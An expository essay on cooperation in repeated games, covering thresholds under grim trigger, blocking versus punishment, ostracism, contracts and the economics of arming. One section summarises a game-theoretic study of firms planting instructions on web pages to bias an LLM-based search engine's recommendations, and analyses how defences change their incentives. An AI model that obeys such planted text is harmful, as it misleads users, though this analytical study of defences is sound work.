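# Cooperation in repeated games when betrayal is blocked

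## Repeated games and the ways to stop betrayal

In a repeated game, the same players meet round after round and can respond to what happened before. Economists and political scientists use such games to explain why people, firms and states keep their bargains even when no court or police force enforces them, because anyone who cheats can expect retaliation later. Much everyday cooperation relies instead on measures that block cheating, so nobody needs to retaliate. For example, banks keep cash in vaults, and a house buyer pays into an account that the seller cannot touch until the keys change hands.

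Betrayal, which game theorists also call "defection", means gaining at a partner's expense, either by taking from them or by withholding what one promised. Blocking means making an attempted betrayal fail, rather than punishing it afterwards. Most of the theory concerns punishment, so this section starts there.

### The dilemma in a single round

The standard model of the temptation to betray is the prisoner's dilemma. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to testify against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), which recounts this history, adds a story closer to ordinary trade. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose has a red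 cap and would prefer a blue one. Each must decide whether to keep the cap or hand it over. Bill is better off keeping his cap whatever Rose does, and the same is true for Rose, so both keep their caps even though both would prefer to swap.

Four payoffs describe the situation. T is what a player gets from betraying a cooperator, R what each gets from mutual cooperation, P what each gets from mutual betrayal, and S what a player gets from cooperating while the other betrays. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The usual numbers are 5, 3, 1 and 0, with Row's payoff first in each cell:

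| | Column cooperates | Column betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row betrays | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by betraying. If Column betrays, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by betraying. Row gets more by betraying either way, and the same holds for Column, so two players who each look after their own payoff get 1 each, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. Each player needs to know only their own payoffs and doesn't have to guess at the other's character. A promise beforehand changes nothing unless something enforces it, because the payoffs stay the same.

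### Retaliation and the cooperation threshold

If the same two players know in advance that they will play exactly 100 rounds, the dilemma survives in theory. Both betray in round 100 because nothing follows it. Since that betrayal is coming anyway, neither gains by cooperating in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real players seldom behave like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in long games of fixed length act much as they do in open-ended ones until the last few rounds. One explanation is that a player who suspects the partner simply returns like for like has reason to cooperate until near the end.

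Theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming the game has no fixed last round. They give each player a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1, which is the weight the player puts on the next round relative to this one. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round counts as 2.7 now, and the same payoff a round later counts as 2.43. δ can represent the player's patience or the chance that another round will follow, and the mathematics is nearly the same either way.

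The simplest threat in such a game is grim trigger: cooperate until the first betrayal, then retaliate for ever after. John Nash described it in his comments on a draft of Flood's report. He also noted that in the open-ended game it is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by departing from it alone. How patient the players must be is a matter of comparing two sums. A player who goes on cooperating collects R in every round:

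R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

A player who betrays now collects T once and P in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP. Solving for δ gives the cooperation threshold, the lowest discount factor at which the threat of lasting retaliation sustains cooperation:

δ* = (T − R)/(T − P)

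For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At that value, cooperating and betraying are both worth 6. At δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 and betraying 9. At δ = 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and betraying about 5.4, so the threat doesn't deter betrayal. If δ is the chance of another round, the players need at least a 50% chance of meeting again for the threat to work.

The numerator is the one-time gain from cheating. The denominator is that gain plus R − P, the loss from each later round of hostility. Lowering T from 5 to 4 reduces the threshold to one third. Raising P from 1 to 2 instead makes hostility hurt less and increases the threshold to two thirds. S does not appear because the victim's loss does not affect the betrayer's total.

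If each person in the cap exchange values their own cap at V and the other's at kV, then P = V, R = kV, S = 0 and T = V + kV, and the threshold discount factor is 1/k. A swap that doubles the value of what each side has needs a discount factor of at least 0.5, while one that multiplies it by five needs only 0.2. Retaliation therefore protects valuable trade more easily than marginal trade, at least when the temptation grows no faster than it does here.

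A threat works only if the victim would carry it out, and punishing can hurt the punisher. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) describes how this can lead to a regress, in which players who fail to punish must be punished, as must those who fail to punish them, and so on. Grim trigger avoids the regress because mutual betrayal is already what self-interested players do in a single round, so once it has begun, neither gains by stopping alone. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) used this kind of permanent return to one-round behaviour to support cooperative outcomes in repeated games generally. In the prisoner's dilemma, no harsher threat would lower δ*, since a player who always betrays gets at least P per round whatever the partner does.

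Below the threshold, players cannot sustain steady cooperation, but they may still sustain a more limited arrangement. With the same payoffs, two players could take turns, one collecting 5 while the other collects 0, and the threat of permanent hostility would sustain this arrangement when δ is at least 0.25. This is worse than steady cooperation because the pair shares 5 per round instead of 6.

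Fudenberg and Maskin proved the folk theorem for two-player games with discounting. It implies that sufficiently patient players can sustain in equilibrium any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the other can force on them, which here is P. Mutual betrayal in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) reports that critics fault the theory for this lack of a sharp prediction.

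### Punishing, blocking and removing the gain

Under grim trigger, a betrayal succeeds. The betrayer receives T, and the other player punishes him in later rounds. Similarly, a shop that identifies a thief on camera and bans him punishes him after the theft. A shop that keeps its phones in a locked cabinet blocks the attempt. Clothes shops can remove the gain from a successful theft with tags that contain a vial of ink, which breaks if someone forces the tag off. The thief may get the jacket home, but he can't wear or sell it.

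Criminologists make similar distinctions between ways to prevent crime. *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*, a checklist from Arizona State University's Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, classes steering locks as increasing the effort of crime, burglar alarms as increasing the risks, and ink tags as reducing the rewards. These categories only loosely match those in game theory. An alarm makes punishment more likely but is not itself a punishment, and a steering lock stops some thieves and slows down the rest, so it is at best a partial block.

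Two kinds of retail tag illustrate the contrast. According to *Retail tagging to prevent shop theft*, a review by the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, electronic tags work mainly by sounding an alarm that helps staff identify a theft, whereas ink tags deny the thief the benefit. In *Reducing the rewards of shoplifting*, DiLonardo and Clarke (1996) compared the two in a chain of clothes shops and concluded that ink tags may be more effective in the same kind of store. Their two small studies of a single chain show that removing the gain can work, but they give little indication of how it would rank elsewhere.

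Writers on military deterrence tend to use two categories, denial and punishment. According to Schaub (2009), a threat deters when it makes defiance worth less to an adversary than compliance, either by reducing the benefits of defiance (denial) or by attaching penalties to it (punishment). Blocking and removing the gain would both count as denial, which is reasonable from the betrayer's side. A thief who cannot open the cabinet and a thief with a ruined jacket both gain nothing, but the shop still has the phone and has lost the jacket. Anyone who cares about the victim's position as well as the betrayer's incentive therefore has to treat blocking as a separate category.

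Blocking also needs different conditions from punishment. Retaliation in a repeated game works only if the victim knows who betrayed them, the two meet again, and the betrayer cares about what happens then. A locked cabinet needs none of these conditions, so it works even against a stranger who is leaving town that night. But locks and guards cost money even in a year without thieves, while a threat of retaliation can cost almost nothing if nobody tests it.

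### Taking and withholding

The shop examples, burglary and armed attack all involve taking. The betrayer has to act, so a lock, a wall or a guard can block them. Withholding is harder to stop because the betrayer only has to do nothing, as when a customer does not pay or a contractor who has been paid does not turn up.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a buyer who has paid for a car while the seller still holds the title, and traces the problem to David Hume in the eighteenth century. Hume imagined two neighbouring farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but the farmer whose corn ripens first would have no reason to return the favour once his own harvest was in, and his neighbour knows this. So neither helps, and both lose their harvests, which fences between their farms would not have prevented.

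Blocking this kind of betrayal requires other devices, such as escrow or simultaneous exchange. With escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money and releases it only when the seller has delivered. Simultaneous exchange ties the two transfers together so that neither happens without the other. Choosing at the same moment is not enough, because Bill and Rose do that in the cap game and each still does better by keeping their own cap. If they swap through a locker that opens both doors or neither, nobody can end up with two caps or with none. Only R and P remain possible, and both players prefer R.

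If a party refuses to perform and the two sides of the exchange cannot be tied together, the remaining option is compulsion. A court can transfer a car's title over the seller's objection, or order an employer to deduct a debt from wages before paying the worker. Compulsion works better for money and property than for labour, because nobody can seize a day's careful harvesting from an unwilling neighbour. Forcing people to work usually relies on the threat of punishment.

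Security against theft stops two parties from robbing each other, but because of this distinction, it may not be enough by itself to make them trade.

### Stronger and weaker players

So far, both players have had the same payoffs, but this is true of few real pairs. The stronger player is the one whose attacks succeed more often or who loses less when relations turn hostile. Examples include a state with the larger army and an employer who can replace a worker more easily than the worker can find another job.

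The dilemma remains when the players are unequal. The argument for betrayal holds whenever each player's own payoffs are in the usual order, and it does not require comparing one player's gains with the other's. Each player has a separate threshold for patience. If hostility does the stronger player little harm, P is close to R for that player, who must then be more patient for the threat of retaliation to work.

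A single round can still end in mutual betrayal if only one player's temptation to betray is removed. Suppose Column would rather cooperate with a cooperator, while Row still gains by betraying one. Column can work out that Row will betray, and so betrays too to avoid getting S.

The theory of punishment leaves three questions about blocking open. The first is when blocking makes cooperation the better choice for a player who could still try to cheat or refuse to deal. The second is how much people could save on arming, which means spending resources on attack or defence instead of production, once attacks no longer worked. The third is who benefits when the players are unequal. The security might go mainly to the weaker player, or the stronger one might also gain from having a partner who no longer has to fear attack.

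## How blocking betrayal changes the incentive to cooperate

Blocking betrayal makes it less tempting, but it also weakens the threat of retaliation, because a victim's attempt to betray in return can be blocked too. The net effect on cooperation depends on whether the temptation or the threat shrinks faster, which depends mostly on how much an attempt reduces a player's payoff and how the victim retaliates.

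### A game of theft

Two neighbours play a repeated game with no fixed end date. In each round, each decides whether to try to steal from the other. The thief loses c on every attempt, whether or not it works. An attempt succeeds with probability q, in which case the thief gains g and the victim loses ℓ. Burglars break windows and sell stolen goods cheaply, so ℓ is normally larger than g. The game and its numbers are made up for illustration.

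If a peaceful round counts as zero, the average payoffs are:

- R = 0, when neither tries to steal
- T = qg − c, for the only thief
- S = −qℓ, for the only victim
- P = qg − c − qℓ, when both try

Under grim trigger, any attempt starts a permanent feud in which both sides steal in every round. The general formula for the cooperation threshold was (T − R)/(T − P). Here the numerator is qg − c and the denominator is qℓ, so

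δ* = (qg − c)/(qℓ)

With g = 4, ℓ = 5 and an attempt cost of 1, the threshold falls quickly as the lock improves. The last column shows the threshold when attempts are free.

| Success probability, q | Gain from one attempt (c = 1) | Loss per round of feuding (c = 1) | δ* with c = 1 | δ* with c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
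| 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.80 |

When q falls from 1 to 0.5, the gain from an attempted betrayal drops by two thirds, but a round in which both players attempt betrayal does only a quarter less harm, partly because both still spend resources on their attempts. Since the gain from betrayal shrinks more than the punishment for it, less patient players can sustain cooperation.

If attempting betrayal does not itself lower a player's payoff, the gain from an attempt is 4q and the loss from each round of feuding is q. Blocking reduces both in the same proportion, so the threshold for cooperation stays at 0.8 even when 99 in 100 attempts are blocked.

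Rewriting the formula as δ* = (g − c/q)/ℓ makes the reason clearer. The term c/q is the average cost of a successful theft: a thief who succeeds one time in four needs four attempts on average and bears the cost of each. In this game a shield changes the threshold only by raising this average, so it has no effect on the threshold when attempts cost nothing. This matters in practice because some kinds of attempt cost much more than others. A burglar spends an evening on each house and may get hurt, whereas a program that guesses passwords can make another guess with almost no effort.

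The lock still protects the victim when attempts are free. At q = 0.01, each neighbour in a feud loses 0.01 per round instead of 1. But the peace is as fragile as before, and it depends on the victim being able to retaliate, which he could not do if a theft ruined him.

### Refusing to deal

A victim can also retaliate by ending a profitable relationship. Suppose the neighbours trade, and each gets R from an honest exchange and P from a round without trade. A cheat who succeeds gets T. If the attempt fails, the exchange goes through as agreed and he gets R, but his partner notices and never trades with him again.

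An attempt at no cost is then worth R + q(T − R) in the current round and P in every later one. Comparing this with R for ever gives

δ* = q(T − R)/(q(T − R) + R − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold for cooperation is 0.50 when every attempt at betrayal succeeds, 0.33 when half do and 0.09 when one in ten does. Blocking lowers the threshold even though attempts carry no direct penalty here, because it reduces the expected gain from betrayal. It doesn't change the punishment, in which the cheat loses a trade worth R − P, or 2 per round.

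However, the victim must notice failed betrayals. If victims notice only successful ones, a defense that halves the cheat's gain also halves his chance of losing the trade, so q cancels out and the threshold stays at 0.50. A defense that reveals failed attempts therefore does more for cooperation than one that blocks them unnoticed.

### Expelling cheats from a group

A group can refuse to deal with a member by expelling them. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989) showed in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemma with Ostracism* that expulsion can sustain cooperation even when everyone knows which round will be the last.

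Each round of the game has two phases. First, members decide whom to expel, and a single vote, or "blackball", is enough. Those who remain then choose whether to cooperate, at a personal cost X, in producing something that all members share equally. An expelled member gets −Y for the round and may return in the next one. Y is larger than X, so the penalty for being expelled exceeds the cost of cooperating.

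The threat of expulsion looks doubtful because carrying it out also hurts the group. Output per member rises with the number of people who cooperate, so the others lose a useful worker. The paper opens with a parable in which a tribesman called Uurguu skips the hunt. He asks his fellows to forgive him, correctly pointing out that they will eat less meat if they drive him away, but they expel him anyway.

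Expulsion stops cooperation from unravelling backwards from a known final round. Everyone still cheats in that round, so an extra member adds nothing to it, and the group loses nothing by expelling whoever cheated in the round before. A member who considers cheating in the second-to-last round therefore weighs a saving of less than X against a loss of Y one round later. If he doesn't discount that loss much, he cooperates.

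In earlier rounds, expelling a cheat harms the group somewhat. Members do it because the others blackball anyone who fails to blackball a cheat. A lenient member would bear that penalty alone, whereas the whole group shares the harm from an expulsion. Members therefore cooperate in every round but the last.

This equilibrium is fragile because members are indifferent about expelling a cheat in the final round. A small direct cost of punishing, such as a tax to pay for a prison cell, would make them unwilling to punish in that round, and the whole equilibrium would collapse. There is also another equilibrium, in which everyone always cheats and nobody expels anyone. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's remedy is what they call "a little morality", meaning a slight pleasure in expelling wrongdoers. This pleasure makes members willing to expel cheats, can outweigh small costs of doing so, and makes cooperation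 until the last round the only equilibrium. It is a much weaker assumption than unconditional honesty, though it does give up pure self-interest.

In games without a known end, expulsion widens the range of conditions under which people cooperate. Even very impatient players can be made to cooperate if Y is large enough. A shield would help as it does in trade, by reducing what a cheat can gain while leaving exile just as bad.

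The model applies only to groups that can expel members and that members want to stay in even when everyone cheats. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen say this rules out most price-fixing cartels, which cannot throw a price-cutter out of the industry. Exile can enforce bad customs as well as good ones. In one of their examples, six players would each earn 200 over two rounds by behaving sensibly. But if the group expels anyone who breaks a wasteful custom in the first round, each player follows it and earns 125, because a player who broke it would gain 40 and then lose 150. They suggest that the threat of exile might also keep traders from hiring Black workers.

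Expulsion also requires members to know who cheated. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, studied groups that have to learn this from the victims. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol work together in pairs, and Ann cheats Bob. Bob is supposed to warn Carol. But if the group will shun Ann permanently, Bob has already lost her as a partner and no longer has to worry that she will punish him for cheating Carol. Carol, unaware of this, still puts in the high effort that suits a group of three, so Bob does better by keeping quiet and cheating her.

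In the paper's example, if people had to reveal everything they knew, permanent ostracism would sustain twice as much effort as a pair can sustain through its own retaliation alone. When people can choose what to reveal, permanent ostracism sustains no more effort than the pair could alone. Temporary exclusion can sustain more if the players are patient enough or the group is large enough, because Bob looks forward to working with Ann again when the exclusion ends, which gives him a reason to stay honest with Carol.

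Blocking can help here even if it stops only one side from cheating. Ali and Miller (2021) argue in *Communication and Cooperation in Markets* that traders who could both gain by cheating will report cheats truthfully only when the volume of trade is low. If only one side can gain, the need for honest reports does not limit trade. They therefore see large benefits in having one side move first or having outside enforcement guarantee its cooperation. For example, if the buyer's payment were held in escrow, traders would need to rely on gossip only to keep the seller honest.

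### When better defence makes cooperation harder

In the games discussed so far, a better shield either lowers the threshold or leaves it unchanged. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) describes a case where a better shield can raise it.

In this setting, a search engine uses a language model to write answers from web pages. Two firms sell the same product, and each can plant instructions or misleading text on its own pages to make the model recommend its product over its rival's. If neither does, they evenly split a market of size 1, so R is ½. An attack costs c per round and works with probability p, which corresponds to q in the theft game. A successful attack on a passive rival captures the whole market, and a failed one leaves it evenly split. If both firms attack and both succeed, the answers get worse, some users leave, and the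 firms share a smaller market of size β < 1.

In the notation used here, this gives:

- T = ½(1 + p) − c
- S = ½(1 − p)
- P = ½βp² + p(1 − p) + ½(1 − p)² − c

The first term of P covers the case where both attacks succeed, the second the case where only the firm's own attack does, and the third the case where both fail. Under grim trigger, Hu obtains

δ* = (p − 2c)/(p + (1 − β)p²)

Hu considers three kinds of attack cost: a fixed amount, an amount proportional to p, and one that grows with the square of p. For β = 0.4, the formula gives these thresholds:

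| Success probability, p | c = 0.1 | c = 0.1p | c = 0.1p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.92 |

With a fixed cost, the threshold rises very slightly at first and then falls to zero. With the other two, every improvement in defence makes cooperation harder to sustain.

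A firm that attacks a passive rival gains p/2 − c. A round of mutual attacks costs each firm c + ½(1 − β)p² compared with peace, with p squared because the market shrinks only when both attacks succeed. Halving p therefore halves the gross gain from an attack but cuts the damage to the market to a quarter. Both firms have less to gain from starting a war, but the loss they risk falls by even more.

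A fixed cost limits this effect, but a very small one limits it less. With c = 0.02 instead of 0.1, the threshold rises from 0.60 at p = 1 to 0.73 at p = 0.3, then falls to zero at p = 0.04. At this cost, a defence that stops 70% of attacks makes cooperation harder to sustain than having no defence, while one that stops 96% removes the temptation to betray.

Hu draws three conclusions, some better supported than others: lowering p can make attacks more attractive, attacks can remain attractive even as p approaches zero, and some defences are "futile".

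The first follows from the formula, but the large increases in the table depend on attacks getting cheaper as they become less likely to succeed. That assumption is reasonable when a firm chooses a cruder attack, but less so when a search engine improves its filters, because the attacker then pays as much as before, or more, for a lower chance of success. The fixed-cost column is therefore the better guide for most defences, and in that column the harm is small unless attacks are very cheap.

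The result also depends on the firms retaliating forever. Under tit-for-tat, where a player copies the other's last move, Hu finds a threshold of 1 − 2c/p. The firms take turns attacking and never attack in the same round, so the market never shrinks. With c fixed at 0.1, the threshold falls from 0.80 at p = 1 to 0.60 at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0.2. With a cost proportional to p, it stays at 0.80. These results match those of the theft game when the thief gains exactly what the victim loses.

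The second conclusion is true when costs shrink along with p, but an attack then gains very little. With c = 0.1p and p = 0.01, it gains 0.4% of the market. Any fixed cost above 0.5% of the market would eliminate that gain.

Hu's weakest claim is that some defences are futile. Hu treats a defence as a ceiling on p, the success rate of an attack, and plots the total payoff from betrayal against p. In some cases the payoff peaks at a low value of p, and Hu reasons that a ceiling above that value changes nothing because attackers can still choose it. But the plots use the same p for both firms. The payoff is high at a low p partly because the rival's retaliation is also less likely to succeed, and a firm that lowers its own success rate cannot make its rival do the same.

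The answer is different when each firm chooses its own success rate. With β = 0.4 and any of the three cost functions in the table, a firm never does worse by raising its rate, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore attack as effectively as the defence allows, so lowering the maximum success rate always changes what they do. Lowering it may still make cooperation harder, for the reasons behind the first conclusion, but the defence isn't futile in Hu's sense.

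Hu's analysis of one-time costs is more useful for designing defences. If a firm pays for its attack tools once and can then reuse them, a long war costs it less. With β = 0.4, c = 0.1 and p = 0.5, this raises the threshold from 0.46 to 0.67. A defence that makes attackers start afresh each time is therefore more valuable than one they need to crack only once. Hu also considers firms with unequal success rates and finds that the better attacker needs more patience to stay peaceful.

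### The fear of being betrayed

The thresholds so far assume that each player trusts the other to begin by cooperating. A player who is unsure also worries about S, the payoff he gets if he cooperates and the other doesn't. The standard formula leaves S out. Spagnolo and Blonski, in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, argue that accounting for S often makes cooperation implausible, even where the standard theory allows it.

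They use a concept called risk dominance, which comes from the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. In a choice between two strategies, the risk-dominant one is better for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to follow either. Here the strategies are grim trigger and constant betrayal. A player who tries grim trigger gets R/(1 − δ) if the partner does the same, and S followed by P for ever if the partner betrays. A player who always betrays gets T followed by P for ever against grim trigger, and P for ever against another betrayer. Giving each case a weight of one half, grim trigger is at least as good when

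δ ≥ (T + P − R − S)/(T − S)

For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this gives 0.60, compared with 0.50 under the standard formula. If the victim of a betrayal lost 5 instead of getting 0, the standard threshold would stay the same, but this one would rise to 0.80. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, also derive a threshold strictly above the standard one, from axioms about how players choose between equilibria. Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, credits them with showing that people in experiments predictably cooperate above their threshold.

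Blocking raises S, because an attack that fails doesn't hurt the person who trusted. In the theft game with an attempt cost of 1, the risk-dominance threshold is 0.75 at q = 1, 0.57 at q = 0.5, 0.24 at q = 0.3 and zero at q = 0.25. As q falls, the risk-dominance threshold stays above the standard threshold until both reach zero.

Better locks reduce the trust neighbours need to cooperate. Suppose the neighbours have a discount factor of 0.8, so the standard theory allows peace at every level of defence. With no locks, a neighbour should hold back from stealing only if he thinks there is at least a 38% chance that the other will hold back too. That threshold falls to 17% if locks stop half of all attempts, and to about 4% if they stop 70%. People who hardly trust each other can therefore begin to cooperate if their locks are good enough. A threat of retaliation helps less at a first meeting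 because it doesn't reduce the loss from a first betrayal.

This benefit also disappears when attempts are free (c = 0), because the risk-dominance threshold is then 0.89 for every value of q. The shield reduces the loss from misplaced trust, the gain from stealing and the loss from a feud in the same proportion, so the balance between the two strategies does not change.

### Courts and informal agreements

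Economists who study contracts have found a similar problem with courts, which can enforce only the parts of an agreement that they can verify, such as hours worked or units produced. Employers and workers have to rely on trust for the rest. At Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, half of a worker's pay in a typical year came from a bonus based on management's judgement of cooperation, dependability and similar qualities. A firm that promises such a bonus can refuse to pay it.

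*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) models a firm's temptation to withhold a promised bonus. The firm pays if the future profit it would lose by breaking its word is worth more than the bonus. A worker whom the firm has cheated will not believe further promises, but he may still accept a contract that a court can enforce. The better that contract works, the less the firm loses by cheating him. If it works well enough, no promised bonus is credible, even one that would have produced the best possible result.

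In other circumstances, formal contracts and informal promises reinforce each other. If a formal contract on its own would lose money, a firm that breaks its promise can't profitably switch to one. A better measure of performance then makes the relationship more valuable without raising the firm's payoff after a betrayal, so the firm can credibly promise a larger bonus.

A numerical example from Baker and colleagues contains both cases. They rate the distortion in the objective measure from 0 (a perfect measure) upward. Up to about 0.92, the formal contract is so good that the firm can't credibly promise any bonus. Between 0.92 and 3.17, the firm can credibly promise more as the measure gets worse. Above 3.17, the formal contract is unprofitable by itself, and any improvement in the measure makes the firm's promise more credible.

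Schmidt and Schnitzer (1995), in *The interaction of explicit and implicit contracts*, reach a similar result when a court can enforce one part of a worker's job but not another. Enforcing that part reduces what the worker can gain by shirking. It may also make a breakdown of trust less harmful, since the worker and employer can carry on under the enforceable part. The net effect can be to strengthen or weaken the incentive to cooperate.

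For example, suppose a worker could save 10 by shirking on both hours and quality, and the relationship produces a surplus of 5 per round. Cooperation then needs a discount factor of at least 10/15, or 0.67. Now suppose a court begins to enforce the hours, so the worker can gain only 6, by shirking on quality. If a contract on hours alone produces no surplus, the pair still loses the full 5 per round after a betrayal, and the threshold falls to 6/11, or 0.55. If such a contract produces a surplus of 3, they lose only 2 per round after a betrayal, and the threshold rises to 6/8, or 0.75.

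Schmidt and Schnitzer also point out that the formal contract can do harm even if nobody signs it. Two people may agree informally and threaten to stop dealing with each other forever if either cheats, but the threat is empty if they could write an enforceable contract soon afterwards. The same would apply to neighbours who rely on the fear of a feud but could cheaply fit locks as soon as one began.

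This qualifies the earlier result about refusing to deal. A lock on a door leaves that punishment intact because losing trade still hurts as much as before. A court or an escrow service weakens it by letting people who no longer trust each other keep trading. The danger is greatest when enforcement is good enough to fall back on comfortably but still leaves out something important. If enforcement covers everything that matters, losing informal cooperation does no harm.

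### When honesty pays in a single round

All these complications concern players who still gain on average from attempting betrayal. Once qg falls below c, they lose on average instead. In the theft game with a prize of 4 and an attempt cost of 1, this happens when the success probability falls below 0.25. At q = 0.2, an attempt brings in 0.8 on average and costs 1, so the thief loses on average by trying, whether or not the neighbour also tries.

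Repetition is then unnecessary, and a neighbour does best by not stealing even in the last round of a game with a known end. The threat to steal in return is no longer credible, because anyone who carried it out would lose more than he gained, but there is also no theft left to deter. The same holds in Hu's model when p is below 2c.

Blocking therefore does not need to be perfect if a thief loses a lot by attempting theft. If attempts carry no loss, a thief facing a perfect shield is indifferent between trying and not trying, though even the smallest loss from trying makes honesty the better choice.

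Penalties for failed attempts reduce the amount of blocking needed to deter betrayal. Hu recommends penalising attackers whether or not they succeed, but even a fine on failures alone has a large effect. If a thief who fails has to pay 3, the turning point in the theft game moves from 0.25 to 0.57, so a lock that stops a little under half of all attempts is enough. Someone still has to catch the thief and collect the fine, as with ordinary punishment, but the victim and the thief never need to meet again.

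Larger prizes have the opposite effect. An attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds c/g, the cost of an attempt divided by the prize, so a lock that deters attempts at a small prize may not deter attempts at a large one. If the prize rises from 4 to 400 and an attempt still costs 1, the lock has to stop more than 399 of every 400 attempts to deter them.

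## What defence costs and what secure peace saves

In the theft game, locks are free and thieves cannot buy better tools to beat them. Real owners pay for locks, and burglars respond. When both sides choose how much to spend, the success probability q depends on their spending, and peace can be expensive even if nobody breaks it.

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that where no common power keeps people in check, nobody farms, builds or ships goods, because nobody can count on keeping the results. People waste effort on robbing and guarding, and they also leave useful work undone. Suppose a crop costs 60 to plant and sells for 100. A farmer will plant it only if he expects to keep more than 60% of it. If raiders usually take half, he leaves the field empty, and the 40 in value he could have added is lost even if nobody has bought a weapon.

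### The gain from disarming

The economist James Buchanan treated the social contract as an agreement to disarm. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he imagined people without law who put effort into taking from others and defending what they have, until nobody can do better by changing only their own effort. He called the resulting division of goods the "natural distribution". Everyone can then gain if they all give up some of this effort, and they can divide the resources this frees. Buchanan drew on formal work by Winston Bush. *Some Implications of Anarchy for the Distribution of Property* (1974), by Bush and Lawrence Mayer, models how people divide goods when nobody enforces property rights.

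Suppose two people contest a prize of 100. Each spends 25 on weapons and has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 25 after costs. If they both disarmed and split the prize evenly, each would have 50. Neither would accept less than 25, because he can get that by refusing to disarm, but they can divide the 50 they save on weapons however they agree to.

A person who secretly keeps one rifle while the other disarms can take nearly everything. The payoffs are then roughly T = 100, R = 50, P = 25 and S = 0, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Buchanan therefore wanted a state to enforce the contract. Good defences also make disarming less dangerous, since someone behind a strong wall loses less if his neighbour cheats. But he has to pay for the wall, and how much wall he needs depends on how well arms work against it.

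### How arms affect the chance of winning

Economists describe that relationship with a conflict technology, a function that turns both sides' arming into chances of winning or shares of the prize. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, review the main versions. In the most common one, the ratio form, a side that spends G₁ against an opponent's G₂ wins with probability

p₁ = G₁ᵐ/(G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ)

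The exponent m measures how effective arms are. If one side has 30 units of arms and the other has 10, the better-armed side wins 75% of the time when m = 1, but only 63% when m = 0.5. When m is low, luck matters more and extra arms add less to a side's chance of winning.

Each side keeps buying arms until another unit costs as much as it adds to the side's expected winnings. With equal opponents, a prize of 100 and m no greater than 1, each spends 25m. Together they spend half the prize at m = 1 and a quarter at m = 0.5. They spend the same whether they fight or peacefully divide the prize according to their strength, as long as fighting destroys nothing and neither side minds risk.

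A model with a fixed prize leaves out the lost production that Hobbes described. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also describe a guns-versus-butter model in which each side divides its resources between arms and production, and the two contest everything they produce. If each starts with 100 units and m = 1, each puts 50 into arms. Together they produce 100 instead of 200, and each can expect 50 instead of the 100 it would have in a secure peace. At m = 0.5, each puts a third of its resources into arms and can expect about 67.

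Whether both sides can stay unarmed depends partly on the formula. In the ratio form, one rifle beats none with certainty, so total disarmament cannot last without enforcement or a threat of retaliation. In another common formula, the chances of winning depend on the difference between the two sides' arms, so a tiny advantage gives only a slight edge. If the first unit of arms costs 1 and adds less than one percentage point to the chance of winning a prize of 100, neither side gains by buying it, and both can stay unarmed. When Garfinkel and Skaperdas wrote their review, they knew of no empirical estimates of these formulas. The models can show what makes arming worthwhile, but figures like "half the prize" are not estimates of what real rivals spend.

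### An advantage for the defender

So far, equal arms have meant equal chances. To describe an owner who is easier to protect than to rob, Garfinkel and Skaperdas add a parameter φ, between 0 and 1. With m = 1, the owner keeps the prize with probability

p₁ = φG₁/(φG₁ + (1 − φ)G₂)

If both sides spend the same amount on arms, the owner wins with probability φ. At φ = 0.9, an attacker needs nine times the owner's arms to have an even chance of winning.

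The amount each side spends follows from a short calculation. When both spend G, one more unit of arms raises either side's chance of winning by about φ(1 − φ)/G. Multiplying by the prize of 100 and setting the result equal to the unit's cost of 1 gives

G = φ(1 − φ) × 100

| Defender's advantage, φ | Each side spends | Both spend | Owner's payoff after costs | Attacker's payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
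| 0.5 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 18 | 81 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 2 | 98 | 0.01 |

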